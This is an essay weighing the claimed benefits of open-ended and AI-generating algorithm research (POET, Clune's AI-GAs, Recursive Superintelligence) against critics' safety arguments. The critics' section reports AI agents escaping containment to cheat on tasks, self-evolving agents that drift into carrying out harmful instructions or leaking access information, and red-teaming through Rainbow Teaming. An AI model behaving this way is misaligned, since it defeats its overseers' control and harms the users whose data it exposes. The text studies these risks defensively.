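# The benefits claimed for open-ended and AI-generating algorithm research, and the evidence for them

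## What open-ended and AI-generating research is, and three kinds of benefit

Open-ended search is a family of computer algorithms meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point, as biological evolution does. The idea began in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes such as evolution in computer programs, and later spread to machine learning. In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) proposed the related but more specific goal of an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which would learn by itself how to produce general AI. By general AI he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. Clune also warned that this approach is more dangerous than building AI by hand, because it aims to start a runaway process whose products may not share human values. Researchers who pursue it anyway cite possible benefits ranging from cures for disease to an explanation of how intelligence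 arises. Some of these benefits depend much more than others on how the algorithms work.

### Searching with an archive

In most machine learning, a researcher picks a measure of success, such as the distance a simulated robot walks, and a program adjusts the robot's controller to raise the score. This works badly when raising the score leads the search away from a solution. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* recounts a test in which the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman put virtual wheeled robots in a maze. When they selected robots for straight-line closeness to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that got out, and the rest ended up in dead ends. The success rate rose to 39 of 40 runs when they ignored the exit and selected for unfamiliar behaviour.

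Stanley and his colleagues concluded that a good solution often develops from earlier ones that look nothing like it, which they call stepping stones. Nobody can tell in advance which stepping stones will matter, so an open-ended search usually keeps an archive of varied earlier solutions and builds new ones from them.

Suppose the archive holds designs for walking robots, sorted by height and weight, with the fastest design found so far in each slot. The program picks a design, alters it slightly and measures the new robot's speed, height and weight in a simulator. It stores the new robot if its slot is empty or if it is faster than the robot already there, and otherwise discards it. Then it picks again. A variant of a tall, thin robot may be heavy enough to belong in a different slot and replace the robot there, so an improvement found in one kind of body can spread to others. Clune compares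 this to the microwave oven, which came from radar research rather than from attempts to heat food faster.

### POET: problems that change along with the solutions

The task in the robot example never changes, which limits how long the search can stay interesting. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the problems vary too. Their program keeps a list of pairs, each made up of an environment and an agent. Here, the environment is a two-dimensional obstacle course with some mixture of gaps, stumps and rough ground, and the agent is a small neural network that steers a two-legged walker across it. The list begins with one flat course and an untrained network.

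From then on the program makes new courses by randomly changing the numbers that describe existing ones, such as the width of the gaps. A course can have offspring only once its own walker scores at least 200 on it (230 counts as solving it). The program tries the parent's walker on each new course and rejects the course as too hard if the score is below 50, or too easy if it is above 300. It gives priority to courses unlike those already on the list. Meanwhile it trains every walker on its own course, testing 512 slightly altered copies of the network at each step and shifting the network towards the copies that did well. At intervals it also tries each walker on the other courses, and if one beats a course's current walker, its network replaces the current one. In the main experiments the list held 20 pairs, and the program removed the oldest to make room for new ones.

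Exchanging walkers between courses mattered a good deal. In one run, the walker on a flat course had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. At iteration 400, the program created a version of the course with small stumps and put a copy of the walker on it. The copy kept tripping, but after several hundred iterations it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, the program moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The original walker, trained for 3,000 iterations without any exchange, scored 309 and never stood up.

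Wang and colleagues then checked whether a more direct method could do as well. They trained walkers from scratch on hard courses that POET had created and solved, five times per course. On courses with wide gaps, rough hills and high stumps, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers mostly learned to freeze in front of an obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. Next, the researchers trained walkers on a series of gradually harder courses leading up to each target, using as much computation as POET had spent on it. That often worked for the easiest targets but not for the harder ones. POET itself solved no course in the hardest class when the exchanges were switched off.

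The comparison is biased in POET's favour because every target was a course POET had already solved. It can't show how POET would do on a course someone else had picked, and Wang and colleagues say POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular target. Still, in this small simulated world, some skills seem to have been reachable only by working on other problems first.

### A definition: novel and learnable

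"New and interesting" is a loose standard. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, tried to make it exact. They imagine an observer who watches the things a system produces, which they call artifacts, and tries to predict the ones still to come. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if

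$$\underbrace{\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]}_{\text{novel}}\quad\text{and}\quad\underbrace{\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]}_{\text{learnable}}$$

In words, a less predictable artifact always lies further ahead, and seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and after that nothing gets harder to predict. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails on learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A productive research laboratory can meet both conditions. To a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to foresee and quantum mechanics is harder still, but reading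 the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can learn nothing from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, who finds them obvious. It also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues count POET and AdA, a DeepMind agent that trains on a huge set of generated tasks, as open-ended, but they expect both to level off. A language model trained on a fixed body of text isn't open-ended for any observer who can model that text.

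Usefulness enters the formula only through the choice of $\ell$, which determines which features of an artifact the observer cares about predicting. Hughes and colleagues worry that an open-ended system working on all of mathematics, or on all proteins, could end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins. A system could therefore satisfy the definition without benefiting anyone, so evidence that a system is open-ended does not by itself show that it is beneficial.

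### The manual path and the three pillars

Clune contrasted AI-generating algorithms with what he called the manual path, in which researchers invent the parts of general AI one at a time and then combine them. He thought most machine learning researchers were on that path, usually without saying so. His deliberately incomplete list of candidate parts has more than fifty entries, including attention mechanisms, memory modules and planning algorithms. After finding the parts, researchers would have to fit them together, and a part that works well with some components may fail with others. The successful combinations Clune knew of had roughly six to thirteen parts. He doubted that small teams publishing a few papers a year could combine dozens or hundreds, a job he compared to the Apollo programme.

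An AI-GA would learn the parts and their arrangement instead. Clune divided the research into three pillars:

- Learned architectures. A search program, in place of an engineer, decides how to wire the neural network.
- Learned learning algorithms, or meta-learning. A slow outer process trains a network across many tasks until the network gets good at picking up new ones quickly. Evolution did something similar when, at enormous expense, it produced animals that learn from a few examples.
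- Generated environments. The system makes its own training problems and presents them in an order that suits what its learners can already do. POET was a first step here, and Clune considered this pillar the least understood and probably the hardest.

Clune based his case partly on the history of computer vision. Engineers spent years hand-designing the features that vision systems looked for, but from about 2012 systems that learned everything from data outperformed the hand-designed ones. He expected the design of AI itself to go the same way. He also argued that his approach is the only one known to work, because Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, produced the human mind. That precedent doesn't show that anyone can repeat the feat on affordable computers, and Clune grants that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". He thought, with high uncertainty, that an AI-GA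 was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but he expected the manual path to produce systems more useful to society in the near to middle term.

An AI-GA need not be open-ended. If its makers gave it the goal of passing the Turing test, it would stop once it passed. A program that composed new kinds of music forever would be open-ended but would never produce general AI.

### Language models and self-improving AI

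For a long time the field's main difficulty was getting a search to find things that people would consider interesting. Novelty search relied on researchers to specify which differences counted, and POET could vary only the few obstacle measurements its designers had supplied. After 2022, language models eased both problems. They are the best-known foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Hughes and colleagues describe two uses for them in the search loop. A language model can make meaningful changes to a program or a text, where older methods made random ones. Because it has trained on so much human writing, it can also estimate which candidates a person would find interesting and worth keeping.

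The archive can hold computer code, including the code of AI systems. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Tokyo company's progress in this area. In 2024 the company used a language model to write new methods for training language models. In 2025, with the University of British Columbia, it built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which maintains a lineage of coding agents that rewrite their own code. In March 2026 *Nature* published the company's work on The AI Scientist, a system that does research from the first idea to the written paper. Sakana AI has since opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement.

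That phrase, like self-improving AI, refers to AI that does the research needed to improve its own successor. Richard Socher, who heads the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, uses it strictly. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely* (2026), he says that asking an AI to improve a letter, or even another machine learning system, is "just improvement", whereas recursive improvement automates the whole process of coming up with research ideas, implementing them and validating them. Clune is one of the company's founders. It launched publicly in May 2026 after raising $650 million, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). Its home page describes evolution and human culture as processes that "grow an archive" of discoveries, and the company plans to automate AI research in a similar way before moving on to other sciences.

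Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, now treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as synonyms. Both aim to automate the invention of AI, but their starting points can differ greatly. The 2019 proposal was mainly about intelligence growing from simple beginnings, although it allowed for feeding the system internet data. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine start with language models, which contain a great deal of human knowledge and depend heavily on human engineering. If these systems succeed, they will provide little evidence about whether intelligence can arise from simple conditions.

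### Three kinds of benefit

Some of the promised benefits are general benefits, which any sufficiently capable AI would bring, however it was built. The clearest example is curing disease. Clune writes that superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at a wide range of tasks, could make it possible to cure all diseases. A superintelligence built through the manual path could presumably do the same.

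A route-specific benefit is one that only open-ended or AI-generating research would bring. Clune's main example in 2019 was insight into the origins of intelligence. Biologists have only one known history to study, Earth's, and can't rerun it. With a working AI-generating algorithm, researchers could vary the starting conditions and see which ones intelligence requires, how likely it is to emerge, and how often general intelligence follows the narrow kind. Building an AI by hand would not itself be such an experiment, although the finished AI might help design one.

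By-products are useful things that the research yields even if its main aim fails. One example is Mikayel Samvelyan's method Rainbow Teaming, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024). It keeps an archive of prompts that cause a language model to give undesirable answers, and uses them to generate new ones. Samvelyan, who did his doctorate partly at Meta, reports that the method helped to evaluate and improve the safety of the company's Llama 3 models. A UBC Computer Science (2021) profile of Clune claims more broadly that self-teaching methods may change what kinds of AI people build even if nobody achieves general AI.

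The same promise can fall under more than one heading. Faster science is a general benefit if any very capable AI would bring it. Part of the promise is route-specific, because Clune expects an AI-GA to produce a wide variety of minds and thinks this variety could speed up discovery more than a single general AI would. A new mathematical result found this year by an archive-based search would be a by-product.

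The three kinds of benefit support the research to different degrees. A route-specific benefit counts fully in the research's favor, provided that the research succeeds and the insight really follows. By-products don't depend on that success, but they are mostly reasons to use the techniques, since a company can evolve test prompts from an archive without trying to build a superintelligence.

General benefits are the largest of the three kinds and the hardest to credit to this research, because other routes might have delivered them anyway. They support open-ended or AI-generating work only if it delivers them sooner, more reliably or more safely. Recursive calls open-ended self-improvement the fastest path to superintelligence. Such work would be more reliable if the manual path stalled when researchers tried to combine its parts. Clune argues in a recent essay that it is safer, because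 open-ended methods can expose failures in AI systems that developers then repair. The work may not offer all three advantages at once. In 2019 Clune noted that some ways of making an AI-GA more likely to succeed, such as ruthless competition between simulated agents, could also make the resulting AI's values more dangerous.

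## The advocates' case: what they promise and why

In 2017 the leading advocates of open-ended search promised endless invention. In 2019 Clune listed an explanation of intelligence as the first benefit, and by May 2026 he listed a cure for every disease first. The benefits the advocates expected changed far more than their reasons for expecting the method to work.

### Endless invention

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, called the subject a grand challenge that almost nobody had heard of. They described evolution on Earth as a single run of an algorithm that has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years. An ordinary machine learning program stops once it solves its problem or gets stuck. If programmers could write an algorithm that kept going as evolution has, it might produce new buildings, cars, computer programs, music and art for as long as it ran.

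The advocates envision uses in almost every field. Their list of things people design includes medicines, toys, robots and supermarket drinks. A mathematician could give an open-ended system a few axioms and let it look for surprising proofs. Politicians could use it to find loopholes in a law they were drafting. A video game could keep generating new kinds of content for players to explore, like naturalists on an alien world.

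Some of this already existed on a small scale. Galactic Arms Race, a game from Stanley's laboratory, generates new weapons based on how people play. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website from the same laboratory, bred new images from existing ones, and the archive grew to include insects, animals and faces. The most practical example came from robotics. Clune and three colleagues evolved a large repertoire of walking gaits in one run, and a damaged robot could then search the repertoire for a gait that still worked. Clune puts the recovery time at one to two minutes. The gaits were a useful by-product of the research, even though nobody had built an algorithm that invents forever.

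Nobody was close to building an open-ended algorithm. Stanley and colleagues wrote that the best existing methods stopped producing interesting results within days, and they cautioned readers against congratulating themselves too early. The programs could explore a fixed set of possibilities but couldn't enlarge it. In nature, the adaptations that helped trees survive also created a new way of life for giraffes. POET, which generates its own obstacle courses, was an attempt two years later to add this ability to create new possibilities.

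General AI was only one item on the 2017 list. The article presents open-endedness as a possible path to it, "or *the* path", but also as a broader quest. Stanley's essay *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019) likewise argues that open-endedness belongs beside artificial intelligence among the great challenges of computing. Disease is hardly mentioned. The 2017 article lists curing cancer, but as a separate grand challenge, alongside renewable energy and the unification of physics.

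### Other minds to study

By 2019, advocates mainly promised an understanding of intelligence. Clune expected AI-generating algorithms to help explain how intelligence arises and to supply a variety of minds to study. Different runs would presumably produce different kinds of intelligence, with their own histories and cultures, and people could learn from them in what he called "the ultimate form of cultural travel". He argued that building AI by hand would yield a narrower range of minds, because human imagination limits what engineers design.

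Researchers would then examine how these minds work, much as neuroscientists study animal brains. Features shared by every general intelligence would probably be necessary, and those that varied would be incidental. Clune thought such comparisons could even help people on the manual path by showing them which parts they needed. Stanley has made related claims. He discussed how open-endedness might help neuroscience on the podcast Brain Inspired, and the 2017 article suggests that it would help explain human culture, in which one person's idea becomes a stepping stone for somebody else's.

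These are the clearest benefits anyone has offered that are specific to this route, because their value lies in how the minds came about. They also depend on nearly complete success, since without a working AI-GA there would be no alien minds to compare. Even with one, the comparison might be slow. Clune expected an AI-GA to produce a complicated machine that people did not understand, and he gave this as a reason to keep building intelligence by hand afterwards.

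He argued that the research would produce useful by-products even if it failed to reach general AI. Programs that automatically search for network designs, learning methods and training problems would help with much less ambitious tasks, and engineers on the manual path could use them too. The generated worlds and puzzles might also be interesting in themselves. His group had an early result with Generative Teaching Networks, in which one neural network learns to make training data for another. The student network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from this artificial data than from real examples, even though the artificial images were unrecognisable to people. Recognising handwritten digits is among the easiest tests in machine learning, so the result shows that the technique can work, but not whether it is useful in practice.

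Clune wrote in the opening lines of the 2019 paper that general AI would transform every part of society and speed up science, but he spent little time on these benefits. The one passage about illness, which doesn't mention a cure, illustrates how quickly an AI with roughly human intelligence could learn. If a new disease appeared, he wrote, doctors or AI systems would have to recognise it from very few examples, and such an AI could learn to do so.

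### From faster science to curing all diseases

In 2024 superintelligence became central to the case. Hughes and colleagues predicted that open-ended systems built on foundation models would bring faster scientific and technological breakthroughs, add to knowledge in many fields, and make people more creative by exchanging ideas with them. Their one good example of the last benefit was that human Go players improved their results against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by studying how it played. The example is narrow, as they acknowledge, because skill at a board game does not carry over to science. They also claimed that people will need a steady supply of new solutions to manage the risks of superhuman AI itself, just as societies have had to keep developing norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people.

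Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote that paper, later co-founded Recursive with Clune, Socher and others. In its launch statement of May 2026, the company promises that the methods it develops for AI research will "soon allow us to revolutionize every scientific discipline". It names no disease or particular discovery. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* summarises Rocktäschel's reason for wanting science to run without people. He borrowed from the novelist Stanisław Lem the idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb or fit together. Recursive hopes to get past this barrier by automating the scientific method.

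Clune's personal essay, published the same month, is far more concrete about suffering. He writes of parents saying goodbye to children with leukaemia and of people watching their own parents decline with Alzheimer's disease. He thinks superintelligence could make it possible to cure all diseases. He then lists abundance, resources that do no further damage to the planet, nearly free personal education for everyone, and travel to the stars. His list leaves out the origins of intelligence, which came first on the 2019 list.

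Clune may have changed his mind less than the contrast suggests, because the two texts had different purposes. In 2019 he was trying to interest machine learning researchers in a neglected problem, and many of them would find the origins of intelligence fascinating in themselves. In 2026 he was answering people who asked why he worked on something so dangerous, and scientific curiosity would have been a weak reply. The method had also changed, and the promise that mattered most in 2019 does not suit systems built on language models well.

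In order of date, the advocates have promised the following:

| Promised benefit | Who and when | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Endless new designs, art and games | Stanley and colleagues, 2017 | Route-specific if the invention never ends; single designs are by-products |
| New proofs, and loopholes found in draft laws | Stanley and colleagues, 2017 | General; early finds are by-products |
| Insight into human culture | Stanley and colleagues, 2017 | Route-specific |
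| AI with better values, or safer AI | Stanley and colleagues, 2017; Clune, 2026 | Route-specific for values that evolve in a cooperative world; testing tools are by-products |
| An explanation of how intelligence arises | Clune, 2019 | Route-specific |
| Many kinds of mind to study and learn from | Clune, 2019 | Route-specific |
| Useful narrow AI, borrowed techniques, new puzzles and virtual worlds | Clune, 2019 | By-product |
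| Faster science | Clune, 2019; Hughes and colleagues, 2024; Recursive, 2026 | General, except for any gain from having many kinds of mind |
| Greater human creativity | Hughes and colleagues, 2024 | General; early gains are by-products |
| New ways to manage the risks of superhuman AI | Hughes and colleagues, 2024 | Route-specific only if other AI could not find them |
| Cures for all diseases | Clune, 2026 | General |
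| Abundance, and resources without environmental damage | Clune, 2026 | General |
| Nearly free personal education | Clune, 2026 | General |
| Space travel | Clune, 2026 | General |
| Inventions nobody can yet imagine | Clune, 2026 | General |

The newest promises are almost all general, so a great deal depends on the advocates' reasons for preferring this route to superintelligence.

### Why they expect the method to work

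The argument begins with evolution, which has already produced intelligence once. Stanley and colleagues suggested that programmers could manage something similar, because the process that creates a thing may be much simpler than the thing itself. Nobody could write down the trillions of connections in a human brain, but the rules of variation and selection that led to it might fit into a short program. In *Recursive Superintelligence*, GV, the Google venture capital firm that co-led Recursive's funding round, compares intelligence to flight. Once engineers understood aerodynamics, they built aircraft that fly much faster than birds, and GV expects them to surpass natural intelligence in the same way. It also notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts.

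That figure covers only the running of a finished brain. It excludes the resources evolution used to design one, which an AI-GA would have to reduce. A short program can also take an impossibly long time to run. Clune predicted that researchers would save orders of magnitude of computation by working out which features of evolution matter and leaving out the rest, but he admitted that the manual path might succeed before enough computing power was available for an AI-GA.

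Advocates then claim that machines will take over the design of AI. By 2019 this had begun on a small scale. Programs that search for neural network designs had produced the best results on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard tests of image recognition on which human designers had worked for years. Recursive still relies on this trend in its launch statement. The record supports the narrower claim that a search can improve a design once people have chosen the test and supplied the basic components, but it doesn't show that a search can find everything needed for general intelligence.

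Clune also argued that AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) were probably the quickest route to general AI. An AI-GA could make immediate use of any increase in computing power, and simple methods that can do this have tended to do best in the history of AI. He guessed that it would need fewer basic components than AI designed by hand. A small team could also start work on it at once. He didn't claim to be certain, but wrote that even people who gave AI-GAs only a 1% to 5% chance of producing general AI first should want a corresponding share of research to go into them, provided they accepted that the benefits of getting general AI sooner outweighed the risks.

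Hughes and colleagues made a stronger claim, that superhuman AI has to be open-ended. They reasoned that such an AI, by definition, does many things better than any human can, and that to do so it must discover things people don't know. It couldn't learn these from a fixed collection of human writing. Instead, it would have to form hypotheses, test them against evidence and build on the results, as scientists do. They also thought the supply of good data might soon run out.

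If they are right, the distinction between general and route-specific benefits largely disappears, because nobody could build a superintelligence without some sort of open-ended search. But their definition is broad enough to cover AlphaGo, which learned largely by playing against itself, and the routes they suggest include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A laboratory could satisfy the definition without keeping an archive or imitating evolution. The argument is therefore a good one for letting AI systems learn from their own experience, but it gives little reason to prefer Recursive's version of open-ended search over anyone else's.

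In the last step of the argument, automation spreads from AI research to the rest of science. When Amazon announced a computing deal with the company, Socher said that "AI is code, and AI can code" and that closing this loop properly would automate the scientific method. AI research is a natural place to start because a program can write an experiment, run it on a computer and score it without waiting for a laboratory. Each improvement may also make the program better at finding the next one. Socher told Brandom (2026), in *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, that research in the physical world would follow "eventually".

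Research on self-improving AI could benefit other sciences in two ways, which advocates tend not to distinguish. The methods might transfer, so that a system for generating and testing ideas about AI could do the same for chemistry. Recursive seems to have this in mind when it calls its method a "playbook". Alternatively, self-improvement might produce a superintelligence that is good at chemistry along with everything else, which is closer to the hope in Clune's essay. The methods would transfer only to sciences where researchers can test ideas quickly and cheaply. A superintelligence would depend less on the conditions in each science, but the whole self-improvement project would have to succeed first.

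### Abundance, the environment, education and space

The promise to cure disease at least has this reasoning about automated science behind it. Clune gives each of his other promises a sentence or less and doesn't explain how superintelligence would bring it about. His confidence also varies oddly. He writes that superintelligence "could" make it possible to cure all diseases and "should" create abundance, but that it "will" provide education for everyone.

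Clune's co-founder, Socher, comes closest to explaining how the research would produce abundance. In a July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) described a "Eureka Machine" that would invent future inventions. He agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that new knowledge and new tools drive economic growth, and said he expected AI to expand the economy. More invention could well increase output, but a larger economy can still leave many people poor. Clune accepts this, and writes that society would have to completely rethink how it allocates resources for the least well-off to benefit.

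Abundance also has a physical limit, which Socher has pointed out in a different argument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*, reports that when Socher was asked in December about the fear of AI-run factories turning out endless robots, he replied, "Have you heard of this thing called the supply chain?" Such a factory would still need supplies, and a self-improving AI would still need computing power. If shortages of materials would hold back an army of robots, they would also hold back abundance, since both depend on making many physical things quickly.

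Clune treats environmental damage as mainly a problem of knowledge. He writes that people are destroying ecosystems because we don't know how to give humans what they want without doing so. Where that is true, a better battery or a new way of growing food would help a great deal. It is less true where a cleaner method already exists but people won't pay for it or disagree about who should.

In his 2019 paper, Clune comes closer to an argument when he discusses how invention works. He thinks people a few hundred years ago would have failed to find clean energy if they had searched for it by rewarding each small cut in carbon emissions. In his account, nuclear power came from someone (evidently Einstein) wondering about light beams and moving trains, and no one could have known that these thoughts led towards a power station. An open-ended search, with its archive, might find such indirect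 paths.

This is a reason to expect surprising inventions, but it gives little reason to expect any particular one, because a search that does not aim at clean energy may never find it. POET can't guarantee reaching a chosen obstacle course, and repairing the climate is also a chosen target. The 2026 essay avoids this problem by relying on superintelligence, which people could ask for clean energy directly, but this also makes the benefit general.

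Education is the easiest of these promises to believe, and it may need the least new research. Copying software costs almost nothing, and ordinary chatbots already explain school subjects to people who ask. Clune also raised a stranger idea in the 2019 paper. After finding that a neural network could learn from images that look meaningless to people, he wondered whether similar artificial data might rapidly train human brains too. If it worked, education would benefit from this research in particular, not just from AI in general, but he raised it only as an open question and did not return to it.

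Space travel gets the least support, only a single clause about exploring the stars. The 2019 paper made a more modest claim about space, that experiments with AI-GAs might help people judge how common intelligence is elsewhere in the universe.

### Who makes the case, and what they stand to gain

When Clune wrote the 2019 paper, he worked at Uber's AI laboratory and the University of Wyoming. Everyone who wrote the 2024 paper worked at Google DeepMind. By 2026, several leading advocates had a direct financial interest in the argument. According to The Next Web (2026), Recursive has eight founders, including former researchers from DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and its advisers include Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. Socher also runs the search company You.com and is managing partner of the AI investment firm AIX Ventures, according to Hachette Book Group's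 *Richard Socher*.

Recursive raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Tech.eu reported that it had fewer than 30 employees at the time, which values the company at more than $150 million per employee. The venture firms GV and Greycroft led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. The chip makers could gain from their shares and also from selling more chips if the research increases demand. In July, Recursive committed $410 million, about two-thirds of what it had raised, to a multi-year computing deal with Amazon's cloud business. Dina (2026) reports in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that Recursive calls this the smallest such deal it will sign.

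None of this makes the arguments wrong. Advocates had published the appeal to evolution and the prediction that machines would take over the design of AI years before the company existed, when open-ended search was obscure and had little funding. The claims of general benefits deserve more caution, because they became the main argument at about the time the advocates began raising money for superintelligence. A valuation can't show whether the arguments are right, since it reflects investors' hopes.

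The money weakens one of the original arguments, that society was investing too little in this path. Clune was confident of this in 2019, and he was probably right at the time. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026) reports that start-ups working on self-improving AI raised more than $3 billion in the six months to October, and more than $5 billion since the start of the year. These companies take several technical approaches, and not all of the money supports open-ended search. Two of them raised more than Recursive did. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a leading developer of AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion, and Discovery Loop, co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1 billion.

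## The critics' case: why the promised benefits may not justify the research

Many critics of this research agree with its advocates that very capable AI could do a great deal of good. In 2024 Clune co-wrote an article in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio now urges researchers who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies, while Clune has helped found a new one. They disagree about whether the benefits justify building self-improving AI in this way now.

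### Safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that safety has to come first, though they think open-ended AI could speed up scientific discovery and don't ask anyone to stop the research. They reason that an aircraft engineer can usually define a safety failure as a departure from what the designers intended, but nobody can list the possible failures of a program whose products nobody has specified. They therefore define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, even when the products are new.

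Open-ended systems, they argue, undermine this ability by their nature, since the definition from Hughes and colleagues requires novelty. Let $P_t(A_T)$ be the probability that an observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts gives to artifact number $T$. Sheth and colleagues assume that a larger prediction error means a smaller probability, and conclude that

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[P_t(A_{T'})]<\mathbb{E}[P_t(A_T)]$$

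An open-ended system will always go on to produce an artifact that looks less likely, judged from today, than any it produced before. If the system makes scientific discoveries, one of them could be the recipe for a dangerous virus, and the people who start the system could not foresee it.

The formula is slightly too strong because its assumption holds for a single prediction but not always for averages. For example, an observer might always give one artifact a 50% chance, and give another 99% in six runs out of ten and 1% in the other four. The second artifact would have a larger average error on the usual logarithmic measure, but also a larger average probability, about 60%. Stating the conclusion in terms of error would fix this.

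A bigger problem is that an unpredictable system can still be safe. A listener may not know what tune a music program will write next and still be sure that it won't hurt anyone. The definition also requires learnability, so an observer gets better at predicting the system's output by watching it. The argument is therefore strongest against approving a system once and then leaving it to run, especially in fields like biology, where some possible products are very harmful.

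The rest of their case is mainly about control. In reinforcement learning, the reward gives people some idea of what the trained system will do, because the system will tend to do whatever scores well. An open-ended search has no such fixed target, so its designers can only set it up in a way that seems likely to produce good results. Rules that suited the early system may not suit a later one with new skills. The system's goals may also change, so a safety test it passes may be a poor guide to its behavior a few months later.

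Sheth and colleagues use human evolution to show how a search can produce goals that differ from the ones it rewards. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people crave sugar and use contraception. In groups, competition can also push agents into harming one another even if none of them wants to. When something goes wrong, the cause may be hard to find. An engineer could rerun the search with one setting changed, but small differences compound over a long run, making the effect of that setting hard to separate from the effects of later random events.

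They conclude that developers can't have speed, novelty and safety all at once. In games and art, where the risks are low, they would accept less safety. In drug discovery they would put safety first and accept slower and less original results. They support this trade-off with examples rather than measurements, and better oversight might ease it. But if they are right, the promise of cures conflicts with the promise of very fast discovery, because medicine is one of the fields where the search would need the most care.

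Their remedies are fairly practical. A system could explore only within a set distance of what people know to be safe, or limit how complex its products become so that human reviewers can keep up. A monitor that needs few resources could check every product and send the suspicious ones to a reviewer that needs more. A second open-ended system could search in advance for harmful things the first might produce.

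The same five researchers took a firmer position in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They now describe the risks as different in kind from those of AI systems that stay fixed or have a limited task. They doubt that existing safety methods alone will be enough, and they want researchers to address the risks before anyone deploys open-ended agents on a large scale. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from one researcher's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, concedes that overly tight constraints could limit the creativity that makes these systems valuable.

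Large-scale deployment is an awkward place to draw the line for self-improving AI, because such a system might go through many generations entirely on a company's own computers before the company had anything to sell.

Sheth and colleagues list three objections to their own view: too much caution could hold back progress, present systems may be too weak to do much harm, and safety work may be pointless if nobody can control open-ended systems anyway. On the first, they say elsewhere in the paper that a few fixed rules would close off part of the search and leave the system free to explore the rest. The second has weakened since 2025. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, though his evidence is about AI agents in general, not open-ended systems specifically. The third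 is a strange defence of the research, because if nobody can control these systems, that is a better reason not to build them.

A stronger reply from advocates is that the problem isn't specific to their approach. In 2020, Clune, Lehman and Adrien Ecoffet published their own paper on the tension between control and creativity in open-ended AI. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, reviewing it in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, expected the safety work to be very similar to that needed for general AI built with deep reinforcement learning, differing in difficulty but not in kind.

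Research on self-evolving agents, which change their own models, memory, tools or workflows, now gives the critics some support. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Shao and colleagues' *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) showed that safety can degrade through each of these four kinds of change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) gives the example of agents that train on their own data and then carry out harmful instructions they used to refuse.

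*SEABench* (2026) pairs an agent that updates itself with a matching agent that doesn't. In its opening example, the self-updating agent changes its own control program after feedback on one task. The change helps with that task, but in a later one it leads the agent to disclose access information that the matching agent keeps private.

Agents that change themselves seem able to go wrong in a way that fixed agents cannot. But an agent can save memories and rewrite its tools without any open-ended search, and any AI company might build one. The risk therefore counts against open-ended research only to the extent that the research makes such agents more common or more powerful.

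Clune accepts most of what these critics say about the danger, but he argues that open-ended methods can also make AI safer by exposing its failures. Sheth and colleagues also recommend using them for this.

### Getting the benefits from other kinds of AI

If a less dangerous kind of AI could cure diseases, the hope of cures would be little reason to build a self-improving one. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, made this argument about cancer in a 2026 essay and in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology. She is enthusiastic about AI in medicine but objects to companies treating the success of specialised tools as evidence that superintelligence will cure cancer.

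Her examples are programs that find breast cancer in mammograms, predict whether a new compound will be toxic, or help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. Each learned from a large collection of good examples, and she says that start-ups and universities are developing them, not the large AI companies. She also attributes the success of AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to the decades scientists had spent filling a public database with protein sequences and structures.

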